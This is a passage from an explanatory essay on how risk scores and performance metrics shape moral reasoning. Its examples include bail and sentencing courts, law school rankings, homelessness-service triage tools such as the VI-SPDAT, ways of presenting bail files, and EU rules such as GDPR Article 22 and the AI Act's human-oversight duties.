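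Judges can also differ in how they respond to a tool. Stevenson and Doleac found that among the half of judges who responded most, sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants, but they found no such increase statewide. In Kentucky, Albright (2023) found that uneven use of the new recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A statewide average could similarly stay the same if a tool led some judges to focus on efficiency and made others more alert to what it left out, but nobody has measured whether that happens.

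Where the law lets judges consider only flight and new crime, they are supposed to think about risk with or without a score, so a score may have little to change. If bail decisions there stay the same after a court adopts scores, the scores may have had no effect on moral reasoning, or the law may already have had the effect that critics attribute to scores. Virginia is more informative because its sentencing judges were free to consider blame. Their decisions suggest a limited shift towards risk, with the traditional leniency towards the young mostly intact.

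These courts also rarely gave judges the kind of number the experiments tested. Virginia's judges saw a ticked or empty box, Kentucky's heard one of three words, and Pennsylvania's got a phrase that most of them never noticed. The PSA gives numbers, but only from 1 to 6. The modest effects in court records therefore can't establish what would happen if judges routinely read that a defendant had a 27% chance of missing court.

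Selective use of scores is the hardest possibility to detect from decisions. Esthappan heard judges open hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. They cited a score when it supported a ruling, and when it didn't, they said "despite" the score and gave another reason. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases exactly as she would have without a tool, and the score supports her decision in 70 of them. A study of outcomes would correctly find no effect. But in those 70 cases she can now tell the defendant that his score is the reason, when she might once have had to explain what he had done or why the law allowed her to hold him.

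## How organisations turn scores into goals and reasons

A judge may cite a risk score even when it has not changed her decision. Clerks, lawyers and new judges who hear her cite it learn which reasons the court accepts. Over several years, this can change an institution, even if the score never changes the mind of anyone who was there at the start. A half-hour experiment can't detect such a slow change, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and observation.

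### A housing office after five years

The hypothetical housing office that promised Dev his old flat also ranks him last. In the first year, the ranking is one of several documents in his file. The officer reads it, finds Dev's letter and gives him the flat.

In the second year, her manager starts receiving a monthly figure for the share of flats that went to the top-ranked applicant. He has never met any of the applicants, and Dev appears in the figure only as a miss. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) is a published conversation about managing universities. In it Espeland, the sociologist who studied the Orme Dam dispute, observes that a judgement looks more factual and more certain to people who are further away from those who made it.

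In the third year, the manager asks for a written explanation only when a flat goes to someone other than the top scorer. Suppose the officer thinks the ranking is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and used to override it in all of them. If each explanation takes an afternoon, she may write one for each of the four worst cases and follow the ranking in the other six. The share of flats that go to the top scorer then rises from 90% to 96%, and the manager may conclude that the ranking has improved.

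By the fifth year, half the officers have never worked without the form. When a councillor asks why someone got a flat, "she had the highest score" is accepted without further questions, but "we promised him" has to be explained.

An office's moral frame can change without any individual in it changing theirs. The officer may value promises as much as ever, but her decisions change because departing from the ranking takes effort, and her stated reasons change because one kind is easier to defend. Colleagues who learned the job from the form may never think to check whether the office owes an applicant anything.

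### Law schools and their rank

American law schools went through something similar when the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them. Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans and other staff, many of whom still remembered working before the rankings. They call what they found reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because they are being measured.

Their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* identifies two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Applicants choose schools partly by rank, so a school that rises attracts applicants with better test scores, which help it keep its higher rank. The second is commensuration, which gives every school an exact position relative to every other, so a school can fall just because a rival has risen.

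Law schools moved money and places towards whatever the ranking counted, whether or not this improved legal education. They spent more on scholarships for applicants with high admission-test scores, and on brochures for the academics and lawyers whose opinions of each school counted in the ranking. Some steered applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, whose students were not counted in the ranking at the time.

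Schools also went through something like the later steps in the housing office's story. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions to a new ranking that ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of dismissal. Associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low, and people who were good at managing the numbers were taking over such posts. Candidates for dean had to explain in interviews what they would do about the ranking or the school's reputation.

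*U.S. News* used one formula for all the schools, including those that aimed to train lawyers for public service or to admit people the profession had long marginalised. The formula gave no credit for these missions, just as there was no column for Dev's letter. Espeland says in the conversation with Ossandón that the schools were in effect punished for succeeding at what they had set out to do.

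The deans mostly didn't believe that rank measured quality. Espeland thinks part of their anxiety came from sensing what was best for the school and being unable to do it. Their decisions changed, but their beliefs and professional values apparently did not. Sauder wonders whether more recently appointed deans question the numbers less because they have never known anything else, but he calls this an empirical question.

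A law school ranking rates the school itself, whereas a judge reads a score about somebody else, and her own standing doesn't depend on it. The comparison fits better once managers start to assess officials by how closely they follow the scores, as in the housing office's third year. The ranking also had a large outside audience of applicants, alumni and employers, while few people outside a court ever learn a defendant's score.

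### When the measure replaces the aim

The deans could tell the ranking from the quality it was supposed to measure. People sometimes confuse a measure with the thing it measures, which accounting researchers call surrogation. Suppose a shop wants satisfied customers and tracks satisfaction with a survey. A manager who confuses the two treats the survey score as if it were satisfaction itself, and may start giving the form only to customers who look pleased.

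*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on whether pay encourages surrogation. As predicted, surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. Perhaps people are more likely to remember that no measure is the aim itself when they see several that don't quite agree.

People may substitute measures for aims because a measure such as "survey score" is easier to think about than an aim such as "satisfied customers". In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people processed phrases about measures than phrases about strategy. The scans don't establish that this difference causes the substitution.

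Courts don't pay judges for agreeing with a risk score, so these results apply more directly to managers and agencies. A housing director whose bonus depended only on the share of flats going to top scorers would face the conditions that produced the most surrogation.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, found that managers who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less, but deliberating about it without choosing made no detectable difference. If that carries over to public agencies, asking caseworkers what a scoring tool should achieve and then deciding for them would do little to keep the aim in their minds.

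When an organisation treats a score as the goal itself, which is called surrogation, it can move away from rights-based reasoning without adopting efficiency reasoning. When two law schools compete with scholarships for the same able applicant, one gains in the ranking and the other loses, but the number of able law students stays the same. Someone who cared about the total good would object to that use of the money as strongly as someone who cared about what poorer applicants were owed.

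The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more personal change, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually in numbers, and the simplified version comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, she might buy a step counter for her health and end up walking on a sprained ankle to reach 10,000 steps. Nguyen thinks the simplified versions take over because they are clear to us and easy to justify to others. He objects that we then let outsiders decide what we value, and stop adjusting our values to our own lives.

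An example might be a caseworker who joined the profession to help people and now takes pride in working through the list in score order. She would differ from the deans, who resented the ranking even as they chased it.

Officials probably should not each decide for themselves what standard to apply. A private person may decide what health means to her, but a housing officer who decides for herself what need means may favour people whose troubles resemble her own. Applicants may therefore be safer with a public standard, even if it is cruder than the officer's own. But a public standard doesn't have to be a number. The rule "the office keeps its written promises" is just as public as a points table and leaves an officer no more room to favour her friends.

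### Ranking people who need a home

Homelessness services have gone further than most in ranking people by score. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) explains that the US and Canadian governments require communities to give everyone who seeks help a standard assessment, rank them by priority and match them to whatever is available. This is meant to replace ad hoc, first-come-first-served decisions with a more transparent and efficient process.

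Many communities used the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) to rank homeless people for housing. It turned people's own answers to a questionnaire into a vulnerability score, and a higher score moved them up the queue. A high risk score usually counts against a person, but here it helped to look worse off.

Suppose a city has three vacant flats for the people with the highest scores on its list, which are 12, 11, 9, 8 and 7. The woman who scored 7 answered "no" to three one-point questions, about hospital stays, violence and drug use, because she didn't trust the stranger asking. Accurate answers would have raised her score to 10 and got her a flat. Researchers have raised this problem with the VI-SPDAT, arguing that very vulnerable people can't always speak up for themselves. Others found such tools biased against historically marginalised groups.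 The sector began to phase out the VI-SPDAT in December 2020, but many communities still use such tools because they have nothing to replace them with.

Caseworkers sometimes use scores to justify judgements they have already made. Moon and colleagues describe earlier research by Karusala and others, who found that when a score didn't match a worker's own sense of how vulnerable a client was, the worker would sometimes assess the client again to justify a particular placement. According to Sauder, university departments do much the same when they choose a candidate for the quality of her work and then quote numbers to persuade the people above them.

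This is good evidence that scores can dominate an organisation's language without dominating its members' moral reasoning. But the workaround has drawbacks. A client whose worker is overstretched, or doesn't know how to get a higher score, keeps the lower one. The records will also show close agreement between scores and placements, so a manager who reads them won't learn about the cases in which staff thought the tool was wrong. And since the official reason for every placement is still the score, new workers have to learn the other reasons from colleagues.

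### Conversation as a way to restore context

*Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month project in which researchers and staff at a large Calgary shelter designed a new screen together. The project gave staff an unusual chance to choose how much help they wanted from their data. The shelter can ban clients who endanger others, sometimes for months, and a ban during a Calgary winter can threaten a client's life. Every week, a staff committee reviews the most serious new bans and decides whether to keep, change or lift them.

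The data were case records, not vulnerability scores. The researchers expected staff to want summaries, such as a count of each client's past bans, but staff largely resisted these and asked for the written notes. This is stronger evidence than an interview, because staff chose the slower method for meetings that already covered 20 to 40 people. In a two-hour meeting, that leaves three to six minutes per person.

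They had practical reasons to distrust summaries. One ban was labelled "Harm to Staff", but the note behind it recorded only an attempt. Staff also wrote down bad behaviour much more readily than good behaviour, so anyone with a long record would look worse than they were. One committee member feared that relying on the data alone would make them overlook "the whole person", someone with a family who probably missed them.

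The same committee member compared the technology to a canvas that the staff then painted on. Once everyone had read the record, they asked each other who the client was and what he or she needed. Another member found that colleagues' personal anecdotes about a client made the discussion more compassionate. In one case, a pattern in the data led a worker to pay more attention to the individual. A client disappeared from the check-in data at the start of every month, and the worker asked why and learned that the client was spending an entire disability payment on a hotel. The worker could then ask whether the client would rather spend it on rent.

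Only seven people gave interviews at the end, and they belonged to a committee whose job is to reconsider other people's decisions, so staff elsewhere may be less reflective. Even in this shelter, security staff were more willing than housing staff to follow a protocol based only on the record. Staff also accepted using data alone to sort clients into internal support programmes, where a mistake would do less harm. Espeland sees a similar division in universities, where departments still read and argue about a candidate's work when hiring or granting tenure, because so much depends on the result.

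But arguing about a case takes time. Sauder has felt pressure in university meetings to accept a number and get on with the decision, because nothing would get done if people questioned how every number was made.

### Scarcity without a score

Agencies tend to adopt scores when they have too many clients and too little money, and either the score or the shortage could make staff brisk with people. Toronto helps show how much scarcity can affect staff without a separate risk score. The city has to meet the same federal requirements as other Canadian cities, but it deliberately avoided a tool like the VI-SPDAT after community groups and staff raised concerns about bias. Moon and colleagues interviewed 31 of the city's frontline staff and observed 21 over about 60 hours.

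Toronto's workers keep assessing clients for as long as they know them. One client arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, visibly weak and struggling on the stairs, and told the worker that there were no medical issues. The worker wrote down "no medical issues", to respect the client's right to decide what to disclose, and let the client go and rest. A housing worker would return to the subject once they had built some trust. With a one-off questionnaire, the client could have lost a place in the queue because of that answer.

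But people who phone Toronto's central line for a bed get very little of this. A worker there explained that the main goal was to get callers into a shelter, so she only needed to check whether they qualified. Usually there is no bed, and the caller has to try again a few hours later. After 24 hours, staff must ask the caller some of the same questions again, including one about race. Some callers, desperate for somewhere to sleep, ask why these questions matter.

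The narrow questions in those Toronto calls probably result from the shortage of beds and the data that the government requires, but a researcher who heard the same calls in a city that used vulnerability scores might well blame the scores. The same doubt about cause applies to most field studies of scoring, because an agency short of money has reasons to ration, to monitor its staff and to buy a scoring tool at the same time. The parole office that Lynch studied was part of a system under similar strain.

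Comparing Toronto with a city that uses scores would not settle the matter either, because a city that turns down a scoring tool probably valued individual assessment already. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by studying agencies with similar shortages that adopted the same tool at different times, and conducting interviews before and after each adoption. They could also keep the tool the same and change only whether staff have to justify departing from its scores, since that rule may affect staff's reasoning more than the score does.

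### Metrics for show and metrics as protection

Some organisations adopt a metric without letting it affect their work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures to look legitimate, then keep those procedures separate from what staff do. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool came close to this, since it was formally in place but almost none of the judges Pruss interviewed used it. Charities have a particular reason to collect figures for show, because their funders demand data. Masrani and colleagues cite research in which these demands disrupted the work the funders were paying for.

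A metric kept only for show probably doesn't change moral reasoning, though staff spend hours on forms that they could spend on people. But its role may change. The housing office's ranking was harmless while it was one sheet in the file, and it began to affect decisions only when a manager started counting departures from it.

A score can also protect the person it describes. An applicant who learns that someone with a lower score got the flat has specific grounds for complaint, which an officer's general impression would not provide. In Calgary, four of the seven staff interviewed at the end thought that data supported fairness and accountability. One said that when the screen showed a severe ban on a client with no history of trouble, he would ask what had happened, whereas before he would have assumed the ban was right. Another said the shelter should not keep people from food and safety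 if it "can't prove that they did anything wrong". This rights-based reasoning depended on good records of what clients had done, not on a model's predictions of what they would do.

Clients don't always benefit when staff know more about them. Staff at Toronto's shelters can't see a client's history at other shelters, which is one reason clients have to answer the same questions repeatedly. One shelter worker defended the restriction because staff who had read a difficult client's file might refuse to take the client in. Without the file, the client could have "a fresh start".

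## Ways of presenting a case that could keep rights in view

Courts that use a risk assessment must decide how to present it to the judge. The file can present the risk as a percentage or in words, describe the defendant's life in detail or hardly at all, and put the score first or last. If scores do distract judges from what defendants are owed, a better presentation might prevent some of the harm while keeping the prediction, though several of the obvious improvements could backfire.

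### One bail file in five versions

Suppose the police arrest a man for shoplifting. He works in a warehouse and looks after his daughter, and a model gives him a 30% chance of missing court.

| Version | What the judge reads about risk | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "30% chance of missing court" | Give her an exact belief about p |
| Category | "Moderate risk" | Remove the number that might get extra weight |
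| Frequency | "3 of 10 people like this miss court" | Remind her that the figure describes a group |
| Words only | "He missed one court date, when his daughter was ill" | Put risk and liberty in the same format |
| Score last | Nothing, until she has recorded the legal ground for detention | Make her apply the constraint before she weighs anything |

The percentage is the most informative version, but it is also the most likely to cause quantification fixation, because the facts about the man's job and daughter appear beside it in words.

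Replacing the number with a category leaves the judge to guess what the word means. In a study by McPhee and colleagues, juvenile justice staff took "high" risk to mean anything from 0% to 90%. An assessment can also affect sentencing without a number. The law students in Starr's study saw the ratings only in words, and the ratings still changed the sentences they gave.

Someone also has to set the cutoffs between categories. If "high" starts at 30%, a man at 31% gets the same label as a man at 70%, but a different label from a man at 29%. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) use a mathematical model to suggest that the position of the cutoff could affect how closely judges follow the tool. A judge can act on only so many warnings, so she may respond less to each one as they become more common. The model is not evidence that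 judges actually behave this way.

*Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several formats on 155 people who had served on criminal juries, measuring how dangerous they thought a hypothetical defendant was and what they would do with him. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary for practitioners, advises experts to give jurors several formats together, along with a plan for managing the risk, so that jurors don't overestimate it. The plan may be the most useful part for a bail judge, who could learn from it, but not from a score, that a reminder or a lift to court might bring the defendant back.

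### Three people in ten

Stating a risk as a frequency seems modest, because it makes clear that the model's estimate describes people like the defendant rather than the defendant himself. The evidence suggests that frequencies make people more cautious.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, surveyed all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, of whom 409 responded. The clinicians read summaries about psychiatric patients in hospital and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge. Those who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates, on average, than those who answered in probabilities. But when the researchers gave clinicians the risk, they judged the patient much more dangerous if it was stated as a frequency than as a comparable probability. According to *Communicating Violence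 Risk*, which reports a follow-up survey of 226 psychologists, clinicians in the earlier research were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely".

Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind than percentages do. "20%" describes one patient who probably won't hurt anyone, while "20 out of 100" may make a reader picture the twenty who do. These images might make the patient seem more likely to be violent, raising the reader's estimate of p, or make violence seem worse, raising H, the weight on harm. The results don't show which, but either would keep more people locked up.

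The effect may be weaker for a score that predicts missed court dates than for a violence score, because a missed court date is much less frightening than an assault. A court could also write that 7 out of 10 such people come back to court. Peters and Levin's less numerate students responded strongly to whether a problem described gains or losses, so this wording might well lead to more releases. But it would do so by making the risk feel smaller, without reminding the judge what the man is owed.

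Clinicians also gave lower probabilities when the answer form let them distinguish more finely between small ones, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect. If a court asked judges to write down their own estimate of the risk before seeing the model's, the design of the form would influence their estimates too.

### Words only, and the score last

A file with no score describes both the risk and the man's circumstances in words. When Chang and colleagues put both attributes of a promotion choice in words, people chose much as they did when both were numbers. The Calgary shelter staff also preferred written notes to summaries when they reviewed bans. But how balanced a written file is depends on who writes it. In Utah that was usually the arresting officer, and such a file would describe the theft in full but might not mention the daughter. The judge would also lose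 the model's forecast, and most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Only the fifth version directly addresses the constraint. The judge would first write down which ground in the federal detention statute, if any, allows her to hold a detention hearing. Shoplifting is not a crime of violence, so if nothing suggests that the man will flee, she would write "none" and release him without seeing the 30%.

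For some defendants the two questions are hard to separate, because a serious risk of flight is itself a legal ground for a hearing, so a judge may need a prediction to decide whether the law allows one. She could also write "flight risk" on the form as casually as Kentucky's judges said it over the phone.

Starr, Skeem and colleagues, and Green and Chen all gave participants the assessment together with the rest of the file, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a delay would help. A trial of the fifth version would also have to account for how often judges see a score. Raji and Liu point out that in most trials a judge sees the score in some of her cases and not in others, on the assumption that one case doesn't affect the next. In Dane County, for example, the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Suppose a judge ignores a tool until she sees it in more than 60% of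 her cases, and then follows it. The tool would have no effect in a trial where she saw it in half her cases, but a very large one in a court where she saw it in all of them. The fifth version reduces how often she sees a score, so it could weaken the score's influence for a reason unrelated to the law. Assigning whole courts to one version or the other, and varying how often judges in each see a score, would help to separate the effect of frequency from any effect of the law.

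### Putting numbers on both sides

If judges give a defendant's liberty too little weight because his risk is stated as a number and the harm of detention in words, the court could put numbers on both. The shoplifter's file might list a 30% chance that he will miss court and, if he is detained, 45 days in jail and an 80% chance of losing his job. The judge might then give his liberty proper weight.

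The objection is that a right expressed as a quantity may no longer act as a constraint. If the file gave the man's right to liberty a numerical value, a high enough risk would outweigh it, just as another applicant's needs could outweigh Dev's promise once the promise became points.

A file can state what a man would lose without putting a value on his right. "45 days in jail" describes the loss, and a separate yes-or-no entry can record whether the law allows jail at all. This keeps the right out of the sum on paper, but a judge who sees a page full of figures may still start weighing before she has read that entry, which is a reason to combine this version with the fifth.

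A number can also serve as a limit, for example if a legislature forbade detention below a 20% risk. Domin and Klawitter (2025) tested a similar limit in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making*. They analysed answers from 955 people with management experience, who imagined deciding whether to let a client use an AI system their company had built. The company had already spent a lot on the system, and the client expected to benefit from it. One group read that the system had "too much ethical risk" and that company policy prohibited such systems. The other group read that it had a risk score of 25% and that the policy prohibited systems scoring above 20%.

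Managers who read the words rated their likelihood of releasing the system at 4.65 on average, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely), while those who saw the score averaged 3.87. When asked for their main reason, 46.7% of those without a score chose the answer that the risk was close enough to the company's limit, compared with 25.3% of those with a score. Managers apparently found it easier to treat "too much" as nearly acceptable than a score of 25 against a limit of 20.

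The number here described the danger that a system posed to the people it would affect, whereas in a bail file it describes the danger that a defendant poses to others. It made managers more protective of the people affected, which fits the idea that a number strengthens whichever side of a case it supports. The result also suggests that a rule stated in figures can hold up better than a vague one, which partly answers the objection about constraints.

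The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the group with the score also got a more precise rule. The people left in the score group may also have been more attentive than those in the other group, because Domin and Klawitter asked people who saw a score whether they had noticed it, and dropped 145 of the original 1,100 participants for failing this or a later check. In a second task, some managers learned that the system would screen students, job applicants or people claiming benefits. This made no significant difference to their answers, so they may have been thinking more about the limit than about anyone the system might harm.

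### A chart of the tool's bias

Another approach is to show the decision-maker how a tool treats different groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 American adults, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. They altered the profiles so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending.

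Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they decided alone. In another, they saw an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole. In the third, they also saw a chart showing how biased the AI was, against which group, and which facts contributed most to the bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were wrong half the time.

Daish and colleagues measured bias as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for one group and for the other. The table shows the differences between races in percentage points. The last row shows the difference that chance alone would produce if every participant were unbiased and right 60% of the time, roughly their actual accuracy.

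| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial gap | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The gap fell by more than half, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants who decided alone judged only four people of each race, so one mistake changed their accuracy for that race by 25 points. With the chart, participants judged sixteen of each, so chance differences were more likely to even out. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers did not matter significantly. But the figures in the last row suggest that they did, since chance alone would account for 13 of the 15.5 points by which the gap fell.

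Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% is odd because half the candidates had reoffended, so with 60% accuracy, more than half of all denials must have been correct. The discrepancy probably arises from averaging each participant's percentage when each made only a few denials. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and found the version with the chart harder to use.

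Even a convincing result would concern the equal treatment of groups, as the right in *Castaneda* does. A chart of racial bias gives a judge no reason to ask whether the law allows her to hold a particular person.

### Warnings on the label

Wisconsin requires written warnings with the risk scores that judges see at sentencing. The requirement came from the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. He argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider such scores if they observe certain limits and cautions. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the court required warnings to accompany the scores. Among other things, the warnings must disclose that the company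 keeps its method secret and that studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too harshly.

In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may "consider" a risk score but not "rely" on it. She listed three main factors in sentencing: the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and the need to protect the public. A risk score bears mainly on the third, so her distinction protects the other two, at least in principle. However, an appeal court would struggle to tell from a sentence whether the judge had considered the score or relied on it.

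In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings by asking 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in fifty past cases. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions to grant bail. Plainer language didn't help, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

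When the researchers added stronger measures, such as feedback, payment for correct answers and striking graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less often. Unfortunately, they became less willing to follow it when it was closer to the truth.

In the main version, participants decided before they saw the machine's prediction and could then change their decision. The warnings were equally ineffective when participants saw the prediction from the start. This result doesn't show whether deciding first makes people less responsive to a score.

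The warnings might not have protected rights even if judges had heeded them. They mostly concern how far to trust the tool, so a judge who heeds them will adjust her belief about p but could still never ask what the defendant deserves. A sentence such as "this score is not a legal ground for detention" would address the constraint itself, though the Wisconsin results are a reason not to expect much from adding it.

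### When a score counts as a decision

European law goes further in one respect, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and passes it to lenders. On the face of it, SCHUFA only supplies a number and a human at the bank makes the decision.

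In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court (CJEU) looked at what happened in practice and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

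A score can therefore fall under the rule even when a human has formal authority over the decision. Kentucky's judges usually overrode the recommended default, so they probably would not count as drawing strongly on their tool. A lender that follows the score 97 times in 100 probably would. But agreement with a score is a poor guide to how someone reasoned. One loan officer may look into every applicant's circumstances and end up agreeing with the score, while another agrees without opening the file, and their records will look the same. The ruling gives applicants more protection, but they can't tell from it whether an officer considered their circumstances.

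### Oversight duties that do not yet apply

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the people who oversee AI systems. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

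These duties are not yet in force for that kind of system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and the new starting date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives delays in writing the technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

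Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. An official who avoids it will question the score and sometimes reject it, as most of the judges in Esthappan's interviews did. But she may still think only about risk, or give too much weight to what the score measures because it is expressed as a number. Since February 2025, the Act has also prohibited predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime, however accurate the prediction might be. This ban restricts which scores may exist, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone reads them.

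### What a language model could do differently

A points table doesn't record that the shoplifter missed court because his daughter was ill, but a language model can read this in the file. The model could give the judge a paragraph instead of a number, or sort the facts under the legal grounds they are relevant to.

Research on an older kind of tool suggests that such details are useful. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studies a randomised trial with 1,037 students at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of falling behind and specially trained advisers decided how to help. Students in the programme earned better grades and were more likely to graduate. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information that the algorithm lacked, such as a student's money troubles or career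 plans. Their statistical test can't prove this, but the advisers' notes are consistent with it.

The advisers learned these things by talking to students in more than 5,000 meetings. A language model that read only the university's records would not have had this information, and one that summarised a Utah bail file would mostly reword the arresting officer's account. The advisers were also trying to improve students' results, so the study shows that a wider informational basis is valuable, but it doesn't show that it made anyone think about rights.

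Written advice, like a score, can influence a judge. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice strongly influenced people's moral judgements, whether or not it came with an argument. A model that ended its summary with a recommendation could easily have more influence than a score of 4 out of 6. It would be safer for the model to set out only the facts and the legal grounds, although the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would then apply them.
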